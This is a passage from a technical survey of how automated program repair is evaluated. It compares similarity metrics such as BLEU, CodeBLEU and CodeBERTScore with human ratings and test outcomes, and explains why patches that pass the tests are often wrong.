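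The unofficial Python package gives different results in different versions. For the pair of addition functions described above, its 2024 documentation on GitHub gives a CodeBLEU of 55.4, and the documentation for the version released in November 2026 gives 71.4. BLEU_weight rose from 11.1 to 75.0, while the other three parts are practically identical. The new figure follows from the paper's formula, which uses only single tokens, because the shared tokens have a weight of 15 out of 20. The old figure is what results from weighting the keywords among single tokens and then averaging with the longer n-grams, as in BLEU.

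The PyPI page also warns that an update to the parser's grammar can change the shape of the trees, and therefore the scores, and advises users to record the versions of everything they used. CodeBLEU scores from two papers are hard to compare unless both give the weights, tokeniser and software version.

### Copying the faulty code

The copy baseline in the previous section showed how much of a BLEU score comes from code that was already right. It would be a useful check on CodeBLEU too, but Lu and colleagues left the CodeBLEU column blank for this baseline in their table of repair results. Paul, Hossain and colleagues (2023) warn in *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* that a plain copy can get higher BLEU and CodeBLEU scores without a single exact match. They give no figure either, but this is why they use exact match as their main measure.

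The results Lu and colleagues did publish suggest the same thing. CodeBERT's CodeBLEU, like its BLEU, is higher on the medium methods (87.52) than on the small ones (75.58), although the medium ones are harder to repair.

Paul and colleagues tested models on Java code that a reviewer had commented on. On one of their two datasets, the exact match of the systems they compared ranges from 12.2% to 40.7%, and their CodeBLEU from 80.5 to 88.6. On the other dataset, Review4Repair, the two measures disagree about which system is better:

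| | Exact match | CodeBLEU | Repairs that did what the reviewer asked, according to two developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 29.8% | 53.2 | 53% and 49% |
| Code-DaVinci-Edit-001, an OpenAI model, not fine-tuned | 25.1% | 88.4 | 46% and 41% |

The OpenAI model is 35 points ahead by CodeBLEU. Exact match and both of the developers, who read 340 samples, put CodeT5 ahead.

CodeBLEU has an advantage over exact match when the only problem is how the answer is presented. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo often added an explanation or a heading such as "Fixed Code" to its repairs of the Review4Repair bugs. When Paul and colleagues removed these additions and adjusted the spacing, the model's exact match rose from 6.9% to 22.1%, while its CodeBLEU rose only from 74.9 to 75.9. CodeBLEU was more accurate in this case because the repairs themselves had not changed.

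## Do similarity scores track what programs do?

One small function can show that a similarity score is sometimes wrong, but not how often. To find that out, researchers score many pieces of machine-written code against their references. They then compare the scores with programmers' ratings of the code, as CodeBLEU's designers did, or with whether the code works when run.

Programmers' ratings and test results measure different things. A programmer may give a good rating to code that fails but needs only a small correction, and may overlook a mistake that a test would expose. A similarity score can therefore agree with one measure and not the other.

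Researchers often express the agreement between the score and the yardstick as a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the programs in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Programmers' ratings

Tran, Tran and colleagues (*Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, 2019) tested BLEU on translation from Java to C#. They collected 34,209 Java methods that developers had translated by hand, ran three translation systems on them, and randomly sampled 375 translations from each system. A developer with more than eight years of experience in both languages rated each translation from 0 (useless) to 4 (does the same as the hand translation). BLEU's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.523, 0.570 and 0.658 for the three systems, an average of 0.583.

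BLEU therefore gives some information about quality, but not much about the quality of a single method. Among one system's translations with a BLEU score of about 75, the ratings ran from 1 to 4. One translation scored 67 even though a misplaced brace stopped the program from compiling. Another got the top rating but scored 40, because it used a counting loop where the developers had looped over the items directly.

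BLEU checks the order of tokens only within runs of up to four, so many rearrangements of a program have the same score. Tran and colleagues used this to build a system that shuffles blocks of another system's output. One method it produced begins `public bool } String name )`. The two systems had identical average BLEU scores, but the shuffled code had an average rating of 62% of the maximum, compared with 88% for the original output.

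One developer gave all the ratings, so another developer's ratings might have produced somewhat different correlations. The scale also measures two different things, since a 4 means the translation behaves correctly, but scores from 1 to 3 depend on whether the developer would be willing to fix it.

Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues used more raters. Sixteen programmers judged how helpful short Python snippets were as answers to questions from the website Stack Overflow. Five systems wrote the snippets, three of them versions of TranX. The table shows their ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

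| System | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Programmers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.4 | 31.0 | 8.7 |
| TranX | 28.6 | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| TranX with extra training data | 31.5 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| TranX with extra data and a step that re-sorts its answers | 33.1 | 34.3 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 33.0 | 46.6 | 59.9 |

Codex and the best version of TranX have equal BLEU scores, although the programmers rated Codex 20 points higher. Codex has a clearly higher CodeBLEU score than TranX, but the best TranX scores only three points above the baseline on CodeBLEU, even though the programmers rated the baseline less than a quarter as high as TranX.

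To find out how large a difference in scores must be to be meaningful, Evtikhiev and colleagues added the artificial systems mentioned earlier, for a total of 81, and compared every pair. The table shows how often a score and the programmers' judgments led to different conclusions about a pair, either because only one showed a significant difference or because they favored different systems. ChrF is a translation score that counts shared runs of one to six characters instead of tokens.

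| Difference between the two systems' scores | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant, 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% | 16.2% |
| Significant, 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Significant, 10 points or more | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Not statistically significant | 85.5% | 80.9% | 64.7% |

They conclude that a lead of less than five points on this dataset doesn't show that one system is better. For BLEU, even a five-point threshold is too low, since its results didn't match the programmers' judgments for about one pair in eight when the difference was between five and ten points. The last row shows that equal scores don't imply equal quality, because the programmers usually found a difference between two systems when BLEU showed none.

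On a second dataset, Python classes that describe cards from the game Hearthstone, Evtikhiev and colleagues put the threshold at two points. That threshold doesn't hold for BLEU either, because BLEU disagreed with the raters on 27% of the pairs that were four or more points apart. All the artificial systems in that experiment came from two real ones, so the threshold is based on little data.

Neither threshold carries over directly to program repair. Both come from systems that write code from scratch, whereas a repaired program gets most of its score from code that was already correct. The same difference in score can therefore reflect a very different change in quality.

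Tran and colleagues had already proposed RUBY, a replacement for BLEU that compares graphs of how a program's statements depend on one another. If it can't build the graphs, it compares syntax trees, and if that fails too, it compares the text. In their own study, RUBY's average correlation with the ratings was 0.775, compared with 0.583 for BLEU. But on the Stack Overflow snippets, RUBY's scores conflicted with the programmers' judgments on 19.2% of all pairs, slightly more than BLEU's 18.0%.

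### Test results

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex and HumanEval. Codex wrote many solutions to each of the 164 HumanEval problems, and the researchers ran the solutions and calculated their BLEU scores against the reference solutions. Wrong solutions often scored higher than right ones. The paper graphs the scores for four randomly chosen problems, and in each of them the scores of right and wrong solutions overlap heavily. It gives no correlation, so the result shows that BLEU can't reliably tell whether an individual solution is right, but not how often it fails.

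A more direct test for repair is *FixEval* (Haque, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected Java and Python programs that programming contest sites had rejected, and paired each with the version from the same person that the site later accepted. They also collected the contests' tests, about 25 per problem. They trained two language models, PLBART and CodeT5, to turn the rejected programs into accepted ones. Some versions of the models also received the site's verdict on the program, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". The table gives the results for Java.

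| Method | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Exact match | Candidates that pass every test | Bugs with a passing candidate among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the faulty program | 80.3 | 75.4 | 0% | 0% | – |
| PLBART | 58.5 | 57.2 | 0.5% | 7.5% | 24.1% |
| PLBART with verdict | 59.8 | 58.6 | 1.5% | 8.4% | 27.2% |
| CodeT5 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 3.0% | 8.7% | 24.4% |
| CodeT5 with verdict | 62.5 | 63.7 | 2.5% | 10.9% | 28.0% |

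Here too, copying the faulty code gets the best BLEU and CodeBLEU scores but repairs nothing. Ranking the four trained versions by either score, however, gives the same order as ranking them by the share of candidates that pass, so the scores provide some useful information when comparing systems that work in similar ways.

The size of the differences in similarity scores is misleading, though. Giving CodeT5 the verdict raised the share of passing candidates by about a quarter, but it raised BLEU by only 0.2 points and lowered exact match. PLBART with the verdict repaired more bugs within ten attempts than CodeT5 without it, although PLBART's CodeBLEU was almost five points lower.

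The columns cover different programs, which weakens the comparison. Haque and colleagues calculated the textual scores on the whole test set, about 43,000 Java programs, but ran the models' output for only two programs per problem to save time and memory.

The most recent of these studies, *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 language models on 115 Java problems that call for concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once. Faults in these programs may appear only when the threads take turns in a particular order, so ordinary tests often miss them. The researchers checked the solutions with Java PathFinder, a model checker that systematically tries the possible orders, up to a set limit, and looks for faults such as deadlocks, where threads wait for each other forever. They calculated CodeBLEU from its syntax and data-flow parts alone, to measure logic rather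 than wording.

Programs that passed had a higher median CodeBLEU (53.6) than programs that failed, but the ranges overlapped so much that many failing programs scored higher than passing ones. Some models' averages are just as hard to interpret.

| Model | Programs that passed, out of 115 | CodeBLEU (syntax and data flow) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 57 | 51.4 |
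| WizardCoder (33 billion) | 48 | 45.8 |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | 4 | 53.1 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 3 | 50.3 |

Zephyr scores higher on similarity than Llama 3.3, which solved 14 times as many problems. Mistral scores higher than WizardCoder, although 103 of Mistral's 115 programs did not compile.

Across all 23 models, the rank correlation between CodeBLEU and the number of programs that passed is 0.64. Most of this comes from the four strongest models, which hold the top four places on both measures. Among the other 19, the correlation is only 0.36.

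The model checker can pass incorrect programs, because it finds faults in how threads interact but doesn't check whether a program computes what it should. When Huang and colleagues examined 115 of the passing programs by hand, they judged 106 to be correct. But a few mislabelled programs can't explain Mistral's score, since a program that does not compile is certainly wrong.

### Equivalent pairs that look different

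In the experiments so far, similarity and correctness vary together, so it is hard to tell which one a score tracks. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, separated the two by holding behaviour constant. They took 1,000 pairs of Python programs, each a slow and a fast solution to the same problem, so both programs in a pair do the same thing. A score that measured behaviour would rate all the pairs equally.

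They then measured how alike the two programs in each pair look by averaging the similarity of their text and the similarity of their syntax trees. CodeBLEU's rank correlation with this measure was 0.87. Although every program was equivalent to its reference, CodeBLEU's ranking largely followed how similar the two looked.

Dristi and Dwyer illustrate the problem with a function that checks whether a text is a palindrome, meaning it reads the same in both directions. The function compares the characters at opposite ends and returns false if two differ. Changing `!=` to `==` makes it reject every non-empty palindrome, but the code is still 99% similar to the original by their measure. A correct one-line version that compares the text with its reverse is only 48% similar.

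They built a benchmark of such cases, called LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie"), with 3,117 pairs of Python programs. In 465 pairs, the second program is a faster version of the first, usually written by GPT-4. In the other 2,652, a tool created the second program by making a small change to the first, such as deleting an operator.

Dristi and Dwyer used differential testing to measure how alike the programs in each pair behave, running both on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. They generated 1,000 to 2,000 valid inputs per pair and called the share that gave identical outputs the pair's functional similarity. Functional similarity averaged 0.985 for the faster versions, which looked 64% similar to the originals, and 0.093 for the slightly changed programs, which looked 92% similar.

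On an existing set of program pairs, CodeBLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from functional similarity by 0.27 on average. On LoCaL the average difference was 0.80, which is worse than giving every pair a score of 0.5, since that could never be off by more than 0.5.

LoCaL does not show how often CodeBLEU scores are misleading in ordinary use, because Dristi and Dwyer chose pairs likely to get misleading scores. But its slightly changed programs resemble those found in program repair. Pairs that look alike and behave differently are normal there, because many faulty programs, like `gcd`, are almost identical to their fixes.

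Dristi and Dwyer found 93 papers published between 2021 and 2025 that used CodeBLEU in their evaluation, more than they found for any of the three newer scores they tested.

### CrystalBLEU: ignoring common n-grams

Any two Java programs share many n-grams, such as `) {`, because the language requires them. *CrystalBLEU* (2022), by Eghbali and Pradel, tries to remove the effect of these shared n-grams from BLEU. The published *CrystalBLEU* code counts every n-gram of one to four tokens in a large collection of programs, then excludes the 500 most common from both the matches and the total.

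To illustrate the effect of such a filter on the `gcd` candidates, suppose for simplicity that it ignores exactly the n-grams that contain only keywords, brackets, commas and semicolons.

| | Candidate A (faulty line unchanged) | Candidate B (`gcd(a, b)`) | Candidate C (loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 88.1 | 83.8 | 39.6 |
| BLEU without the ignored n-grams | 86.2 | 81.3 | 38.8 |
| Computes the gcd | no | no | yes |

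The filter has little effect because most of the code that candidates A and B share with the developer patch is specific to this function and copied from the faulty version, rather than common in Java generally.

Eghbali and Pradel judged their score by a measure called distinguishability:

distinguishability = (average score of pairs that behave the same) / (average score of pairs that behave differently)

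A value above 1 means that equivalent programs score higher on average. The pairs that behave differently were made by combining solutions to different problems. Dristi and Dwyer repeated the comparison with 100 equivalent and 100 non-equivalent pairs of Python programs. They then replaced the non-equivalent pairs with new ones, each made of a program and a slightly changed copy that gave a different output on every input tried. The table also includes two scores that use language models, CodeBERTScore and CodeScore, described below.

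| | Average score, equivalent pairs | Distinguishability, solutions to different problems | Distinguishability, slightly changed copies | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 2.97 | 0.51 | 82.8% |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 8.60 | 0.40 | 95.3% |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 28.0% |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 1.33 | 0.60 | 54.9% |

CrystalBLEU was by far the best at telling apart solutions to different problems, which share little except common n-grams. It was the worst in the experiment with slightly changed copies, where it gave the copies an average score of 0.98 and the equivalent programs 0.39. That experiment is the relevant one for repair, because every candidate is an attempt at the same program.

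CodeBERTScore's scores for solutions to different problems already averaged 0.71, so the ratio had little room to change, and its small drop is not a sign of strength. Like the other three scores, CodeBERTScore rated the broken copies above the equivalent programs.

### CodeBERTScore: comparing tokens by meaning

BLEU treats two different tokens as a complete mismatch even if they do the same job. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *CodeBERTScore*, use a language model to recognise related tokens. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the code around it. Tokens with similar roles get vectors that point in similar directions, and the similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The calculation skips punctuation and has three steps:

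- Precision P is the average, over the candidate's tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any token in the reference.
- Recall R is the average, over the reference's tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any token in the candidate.
- The final score is either 2PR / (P + R), which weighs both equally, or 10PR / (9P + R), which gives recall more weight.

In one example from the CodeBERTScore paper, the reference is `shutil.rmtree(folder)`, a Python command that deletes a folder and everything in it. CodeBERTScore ranks `os.rmdir(folder)` first among three candidates because the two commands have related meanings, but `os.rmdir` works only on empty folders. The example shows that comparing meanings helps the metric recognize related code, but also leads it to give high scores to code that does only nearly the right thing.

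Zhou and colleagues compared the same scores with human ratings and with program behaviour. They took the ratings from Evtikhiev and colleagues. For behaviour, they used a Codex model's solutions to the HumanEval problems in four programming languages, each marked by whether it passed all its tests. The table gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation calculated from the numbers of program pairs that a score orders correctly and incorrectly. METEOR is another score from machine translation.

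| | Ratings, Python | Tests, Java | Tests, C++ | Tests, Python | Tests, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.374 | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.350 | 0.496 | 0.175 | 0.366 | 0.261 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.411 | 0.471 | 0.046 | 0.391 | 0.118 |
| METEOR | 0.366 | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| ChrF | 0.470 | 0.532 | 0.319 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.517 | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

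CodeBERTScore is the best or nearly the best in every column. Agreement with the ratings and agreement with the tests should be considered separately, because they can rank metrics differently. METEOR agrees with the ratings slightly less than BLEU does, but it agrees with the tests better than BLEU does in all four languages.

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.32 means that 66% of the pairs are in the right order and 34% are in the wrong order. When CodeBERTScore compares a working JavaScript solution with a broken one for the same problem, it therefore gives the broken one the higher score about a third of the time. CodeBLEU orders about 41% of the C++ pairs wrongly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

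These solutions were also easier to tell apart than most patches, because the model wrote each one from a description. On the 1,000 equivalent pairs, CodeBERTScore correlated with appearance at 0.88, as high as CodeBLEU.

### CodeScore: learning from execution results

CodeScore's designers tried to avoid the influence of appearance by training a language model on execution results. According to Dristi and Dwyer, the model learned from pairs of programs that the designers had run on a little over 100 tests each, and it estimates how similarly two programs behave without running them. On the 1,000 equivalent pairs, CodeScore's correlation with appearance was 0.35, the lowest of the four scores.

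CodeScore's average error was 0.08 on program pairs from its designers' own evaluation set. On LoCaL, it was 0.75, and 0.83 on the slightly changed programs. None of the designers' pairs combined nearly identical code with very different behaviour, so the model probably had little chance to learn that changing one token can break a program.

Dristi and Dwyer therefore retrained the model on about 2,000 pairs and varied the share that came from LoCaL. The average error on held-out LoCaL pairs was 0.46 when none of the training pairs came from LoCaL, 0.15 when a fifth did, and 0.07 when all did. On the designers' pairs, the error changed only from 0.44 to 0.48, but it was always much higher than the original model's 0.08 because the retraining used far less data.

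This result is promising, but it has a simpler possible explanation. In LoCaL, nearly identical programs usually behave differently, while programs that look less alike usually behave the same. A model could do well by learning this rule without understanding any code. The rule would be useless for repair, because correct patches, like incorrect ones, are often nearly identical to the reference. A fair test would need many pairs of programs that look almost the same, about half of which are equivalent.

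### The case for keeping similarity scores

Most mined bug fixes have no tests, and Evtikhiev and colleagues point out that every new programming language or kind of task needs new tests, which take a lot of work to write. The lack of tests is the strongest reason to keep similarity scores, but it does not make them more accurate. When only text is available, exact match is safer because it gives a minimum for the share of correct patches.

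Tests are also less scarce than they used to be. Contest websites supplied tests for *FixEval*, which has far more bugs than Defects4J. Dristi and Dwyer's input generator needs no expected results because the reference program provides them, although they had to check by hand that the generator produced only valid inputs. This method works only if the reference program runs, which rules out most methods mined from commits without their surrounding projects.

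Running code also takes a lot of computing time and can be dangerous, which is why Chen and colleagues built an isolated environment for Codex's programs. But evaluators can run just a sample. Haque and colleagues ran the models' output for about 560 Java programs. With a sample of that size, a result such as 28% of bugs repaired is accurate to within about four percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. BLEU on all 43,000 programs has a smaller sampling error, but it measures similarity to a reference program rather than whether the bug was repaired.

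Another argument is that a patch can fail the tests and still be useful. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the example of removing empty (`None`) values from a Python dictionary. One answer builds the right kind of dictionary but has an extra bracket, and another just lists all the values. Both fail, but a programmer would much rather start from the first. Similarity scores reflect such preferences to some extent, and ChrF and CodeBERTScore do so better than BLEU or CodeBLEU.

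In repair, however, the faulty program is already close to the right answer. A failed patch saves the programmer work only if it is easier to fix than the original, and a plain similarity score doesn't measure this. The argument for crediting near misses also applies only to patches that fail. Scoring these separately, after the tests have run, keeps a near miss from counting as much as a repair.

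Evaluators can also give partial credit for behaviour by counting the share of tests that a patch passes. In *FixEval*, the faulty Java programs already passed 38% of their tests on average, and CodeT5's candidates passed 45% when the verdict was part of the input. That is a modest gain of 7 points over the unchanged programs, whereas CodeT5's BLEU score was 18 points lower than theirs.

Evtikhiev and colleagues also worry that small models may pass too few tests to be distinguished by their results. Similarity scores don't solve this problem reliably. The CodeBLEU scores of three versions of TranX did not differ significantly, though programmers rated them 27, 35 and 40. In *CONCUR*, the seven weakest models solved between 3 and 12 of the 115 problems, and their CodeBLEU scores ranged from 35.7 to 53.1 with no visible relation to how many they solved.

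Finally, a score that misjudges single programs may still rank whole systems correctly, because some of its errors cancel out in the average. The evidence supports this when the difference in scores is large. On the Stack Overflow snippets, CodeBLEU's ranking of systems ten or more points apart always matched the programmers' ranking, and in *CONCUR* the four strongest models had the highest CodeBLEU scores. But systems of very different quality can still tie, as Codex and TranX did on BLEU.

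Systems with the same average score can also differ in usefulness. Evtikhiev and colleagues imagine two systems with an average BLEU of 50. One is useless because its code always scores 50 but never solves the problem. For example, the answer `set(['a','b','b'])` to a request to join three strings scores 48. The other is useful because it writes perfect code half the time, though the rest of its code is worthless.

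Averaging BLEU scores works for comparing repair systems only if the systems leave about the same amount of code unchanged, because BLEU favours the system that changes the least code. The four trained versions in *FixEval* probably did, and BLEU ranked them correctly for Java.

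## Plausible patches: what passing the tests shows

Passing a benchmark's tests is a much better sign of a working repair than a high similarity score, but researchers who checked plausible patches by hand have often found most of them wrong.

### Testing a candidate

A repair system or an evaluator usually tests a candidate in four steps:

1. Apply the candidate to a clean copy of the faulty program.
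2. Compile the program, and reject the candidate if this fails.
3. Run the tests that the faulty program failed, and reject the candidate if any of them still fails.
4. Run the rest of the suite to check that the patch hasn't broken anything that worked before.

A test that exceeds its time limit counts as failed. Early repair researchers called a patch that passed every test "valid". According to *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (2020), researchers now call such a patch "plausible", because someone still has to check whether developers would accept it.

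For `gcd`, RewardRepair's patch without `return` fails at step 2. Candidates A and B compile but crash with a stack overflow at step 3. Candidate C passes all five QuixBugs tests. Step 4 has no tests to run because the faulty function fails the whole suite.

Waiting for tests to time out can use up the time allowed for a repair. Ye and colleagues gave each repair attempt on QuixBugs five minutes, but running the tests once on the faulty `sqrt` program takes six minutes, because six of the tests loop until the 60-second limit stops them. None of the five repair systems found a plausible patch for `sqrt`, and they may have run out of time before they tested one.

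Testing every candidate is often too slow even without endless loops. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Review of Patch Correctness Checking Approaches*, Yang, Wang and colleagues report that the repair system TBar can generate 3,375 candidates for bug 1 of JFreeChart. TBar needs 34 seconds to test one that compiles, so testing them all could take up to 32 hours. PraPR, which edits the compiled program directly and therefore skips step 2, tested its 3,704 candidates for the same bug in 149 seconds. Most other systems save time by stopping at the first plausible patch.

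### A wrong patch that passes

The five QuixBugs tests distinguish candidate C from the two broken ones, but a smaller suite might accept a wrong patch. If the suite had only two tests, gcd(17, 0) = 17 and gcd(13, 13) = 13, the faulty function would pass the first and fail the second, which is enough for a repair system to start work. Together, the two tests execute every line of the function.

A fourth candidate, D, replaces the faulty line with `return b;`. The table shows the results on these tests and on a third, gcd(37, 600) = 1.

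| | gcd(17, 0) = 17 | gcd(13, 13) = 13 | gcd(37, 600) = 1 | BLEU, whole method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (faulty line unchanged) | pass | crash | crash | 88.1 |
| Candidate B (`gcd(a, b)`) | pass | crash | crash | 83.8 |
| Candidate C (loop) | pass | pass | pass | 39.6 |
| Candidate D (`return b`) | pass | pass | returns 600 | 69.9 |

Candidate D passes the two original tests. For 17 and 0, the line above the changed one returns 17, and for 13 and 13, b is the correct answer. When b is not 0, D is right only if b divides a. That holds for 482 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 1 to 100, so D is wrong on 95% of the pairs.

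Candidate D is an overfitting patch: it passes every test in the suite but is wrong on other valid inputs. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Whether a patch overfits depends on the suite as well as on the code. If the test gcd(37, 600) = 1 is added, the same patch fails it and is no longer plausible.

### How many candidates, and when to stop

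Two papers can report different numbers of repaired bugs for the same benchmark because they ran the search differently. *Automated Program Repair* (Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues, 2024) lists several such differences. For example, TBar stops after finding one possible solution, while another system, DLFix, runs for a fixed time. Some researchers tell the system which line is faulty, and others make it find the line. The SynFix evaluation counts a patch as "correct" if it passes the tests, but other papers call such a patch only "plausible".

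Trying more candidates can only increase the number of bugs with a plausible patch. If each candidate passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k candidates passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5%, the chance is 5% for one candidate, 40% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

*Multi-Objective Fine-Tuning for Enhanced Program Repair with LLMs* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) scored language models with five and ten candidate patches per bug. Its benchmark, EvalRepair-Java, adds many more tests to 163 of the HumanEval-Java problems. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one candidate passed.

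| Model | Five candidates | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.9% | 89.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 54.0% | 69.9% |
| StarChat-alpha | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| StarChat-alpha, fine-tuned on bug fixes | 47.9% | 56.4% |

GPT-4 leads CodeLlama by 32 points with five candidates and by 19 with ten. Fine-tuning seems to help StarChat with five candidates and harm it with ten. Each StarChat difference is seven problems, and the models' answers are partly random, so some of this reversal may be chance.

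Generating more candidates also makes it more likely that a wrong patch will pass the tests. For example, each candidate might have a 1% chance of being correct and a 10% chance of being wrong but passing.

| Candidates tried per bug | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs whose first plausible patch is correct | Bugs with a correct patch anywhere among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% | 1% |
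| 10 | 69% | 6% | 10% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 9% | 63% |

With a hundred candidates per bug, the system finds a plausible patch, meaning one that passes the tests, for nearly every bug. The first plausible patch it finds is correct only 9% of the time. Testing all hundred candidates yields a correct patch for 63% of the bugs, but a programmer then has to pick it out from about ten wrong ones that also pass.

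Real systems do better than this because they try the most promising candidates first. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied two such systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 bugs from eight large open-source programs. In their standard configuration, the systems could in principle generate a correct patch for 19 of the bugs. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 bugs with SPR and for 15 with Prophet, which had learned from programmers' past fixes what good patches look like. The first ten patches to pass included a correct one for 14 bugs with SPR and 16 with Prophet.

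Long and Rinard let the systems change more parts of the program and make more kinds of changes. The systems could then generate correct patches for more bugs, but they often found fewer correct patches. Testing the extra candidates took time, and wrong patches that passed the tests came up before the correct one and ended the search. For most of the programs, wrong plausible patches were hundreds of times, and sometimes a thousand times, more common than correct ones. For PHP, whose suite had at least ten times as many tests as any other, wrong ones were only tens of times more common.

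### Checking the patches of early repair systems

GenProg was reported to repair 55 of 105 bugs in C programs. Two related systems, AE and RSRepair, were also reported to do well: AE repaired 54 of the same 105 bugs, and RSRepair repaired all 24 bugs it was tried on. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reapplied the published patches, ran the patched programs on the test inputs, and compared the output with the correct output.

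| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

Most of the patches were not even plausible. They failed tests that the test harness, the software that runs the tests and collects the results, recorded as passed. A program returns a number called an exit code when it ends, and 0 normally means success. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the exit code was 0, not the output. GenProg's search accepted 155 libtiff patches this way, and 137 of them produced wrong output.

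The PHP tests had a stranger fault. The script that ran them was written in PHP, and the harness ran it with the patched copy of PHP, so a patch that made PHP crash also crashed the script. The harness checked only part of the exit status, which could be 0 even after a crash, and it counted such a crash as a success.

Most of the patches that did pass were also wrong. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting some code or leaving a function early. Qi and colleagues explain that often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed the bug, so removing the feature made the test pass. In libtiff, for example, a check against integer overflow (a number too large for the memory set aside for it) contained a mistake. The patches removed the whole check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

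Qi and colleagues wrote Kali to show how little a repair system needs to do to pass the tests. Kali can only remove code, force a condition to be true or false, or insert an early return. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, at least as many of each as GenProg, AE or RSRepair.

### Plausible patches on Defects4J and QuixBugs

In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in Defects4J, so the GenProg result was not peculiar to one set of C programs with poor test scripts. In the experiment on 224 bugs described earlier, they ran Java versions of GenProg and Kali, together with Nopol, and the three systems produced 84 different plausible patches for 47 bugs. The researchers read every patch and judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect. They could not decide about the other 12 because they didn't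 know the programs well enough. The correct patches fixed nine bugs.

The systems produced patches that passed the tests for 21% of the bugs, but they demonstrably repaired only 4%. The researchers ran the random search of their GenProg version only once for nearly all the bugs, so more runs might have found more patches. That would affect both percentages, but it doesn't explain the gap between them.

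On QuixBugs, Ye and colleagues collected 64 plausible patches for 15 of the 40 programs and found that 33 overfitted. Nopol generated one of these for `find_in_sorted`, which looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the search range. Its new condition checks whether the current position is at most 2 and compares the length of the list with one of the numbers in it. This makes no sense as a search rule, but it happened to fit the two failing tests. The patched program gave the wrong result for 168 of 300 further inputs.

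The 64 patches are less informative than their number suggests, because Ye and colleagues kept up to five patches from each repair method, so a program that is easy to patch counts many times. Two programs, `depth_first_search` and `shortest_path_lengths`, account for 25 of the 33 overfitting patches, and two others, `lis` and `quicksort`, account for 22 of the 31 correct ones. The systems correctly repaired seven of the 15 programs that had plausible patches, and every plausible patch for the other eight was wrong.

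PraPR is fast enough that Yang, Wang and colleagues could test every candidate it generated for the bugs in Defects4J 2.0. Of the 1,988 plausible patches it produced, 83 (4%) were correct. An earlier collection of Defects4J patches came from 21 tools, 16 of which stopped early, and 248 of its 902 patches (27%) were correct. Part of the difference probably arises because PraPR kept searching after its first success, although PraPR also makes different kinds of changes.

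Newer systems produce a much larger share of correct patches. *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024) describes D4C, which has a language model write up to ten candidate patches per bug. D4C produced 210 plausible patches, 30 of which were incorrect.

| Systems and bugs | Plausible patches | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg, 105 bugs in C programs | 110 | 5 | 5% |
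| Three systems, 224 Defects4J bugs | 84 | 11 | 13% |
| Five systems, 40 QuixBugs programs | 64 | 31 | 48% |
| PraPR, all candidates, Defects4J 2.0 | 1,988 | 83 | 4% |
| D4C, ten candidates per bug, Defects4J | 210 | 180 | 86% |

A language model usually writes code that a programmer might write, whereas older systems try thousands of mechanical edits, so fewer of the model's wrong patches are likely to pass the tests by accident. The model may also have seen some of the fixes during training. Because the share of plausible patches that are correct differs between systems, multiplying a plausible count by a fixed percentage does not give a reliable correct count.

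D4C's patches can still overfit to the tests. For one bug in jsoup, a library for reading web pages, the failing test used an attribute called `src`, and D4C wrote a patch that worked only for `src`. When at least five of D4C's ten candidates for a bug passed the tests, most of them were correct, so agreement among candidates may help to identify patches worth trusting.

### What stronger tests do

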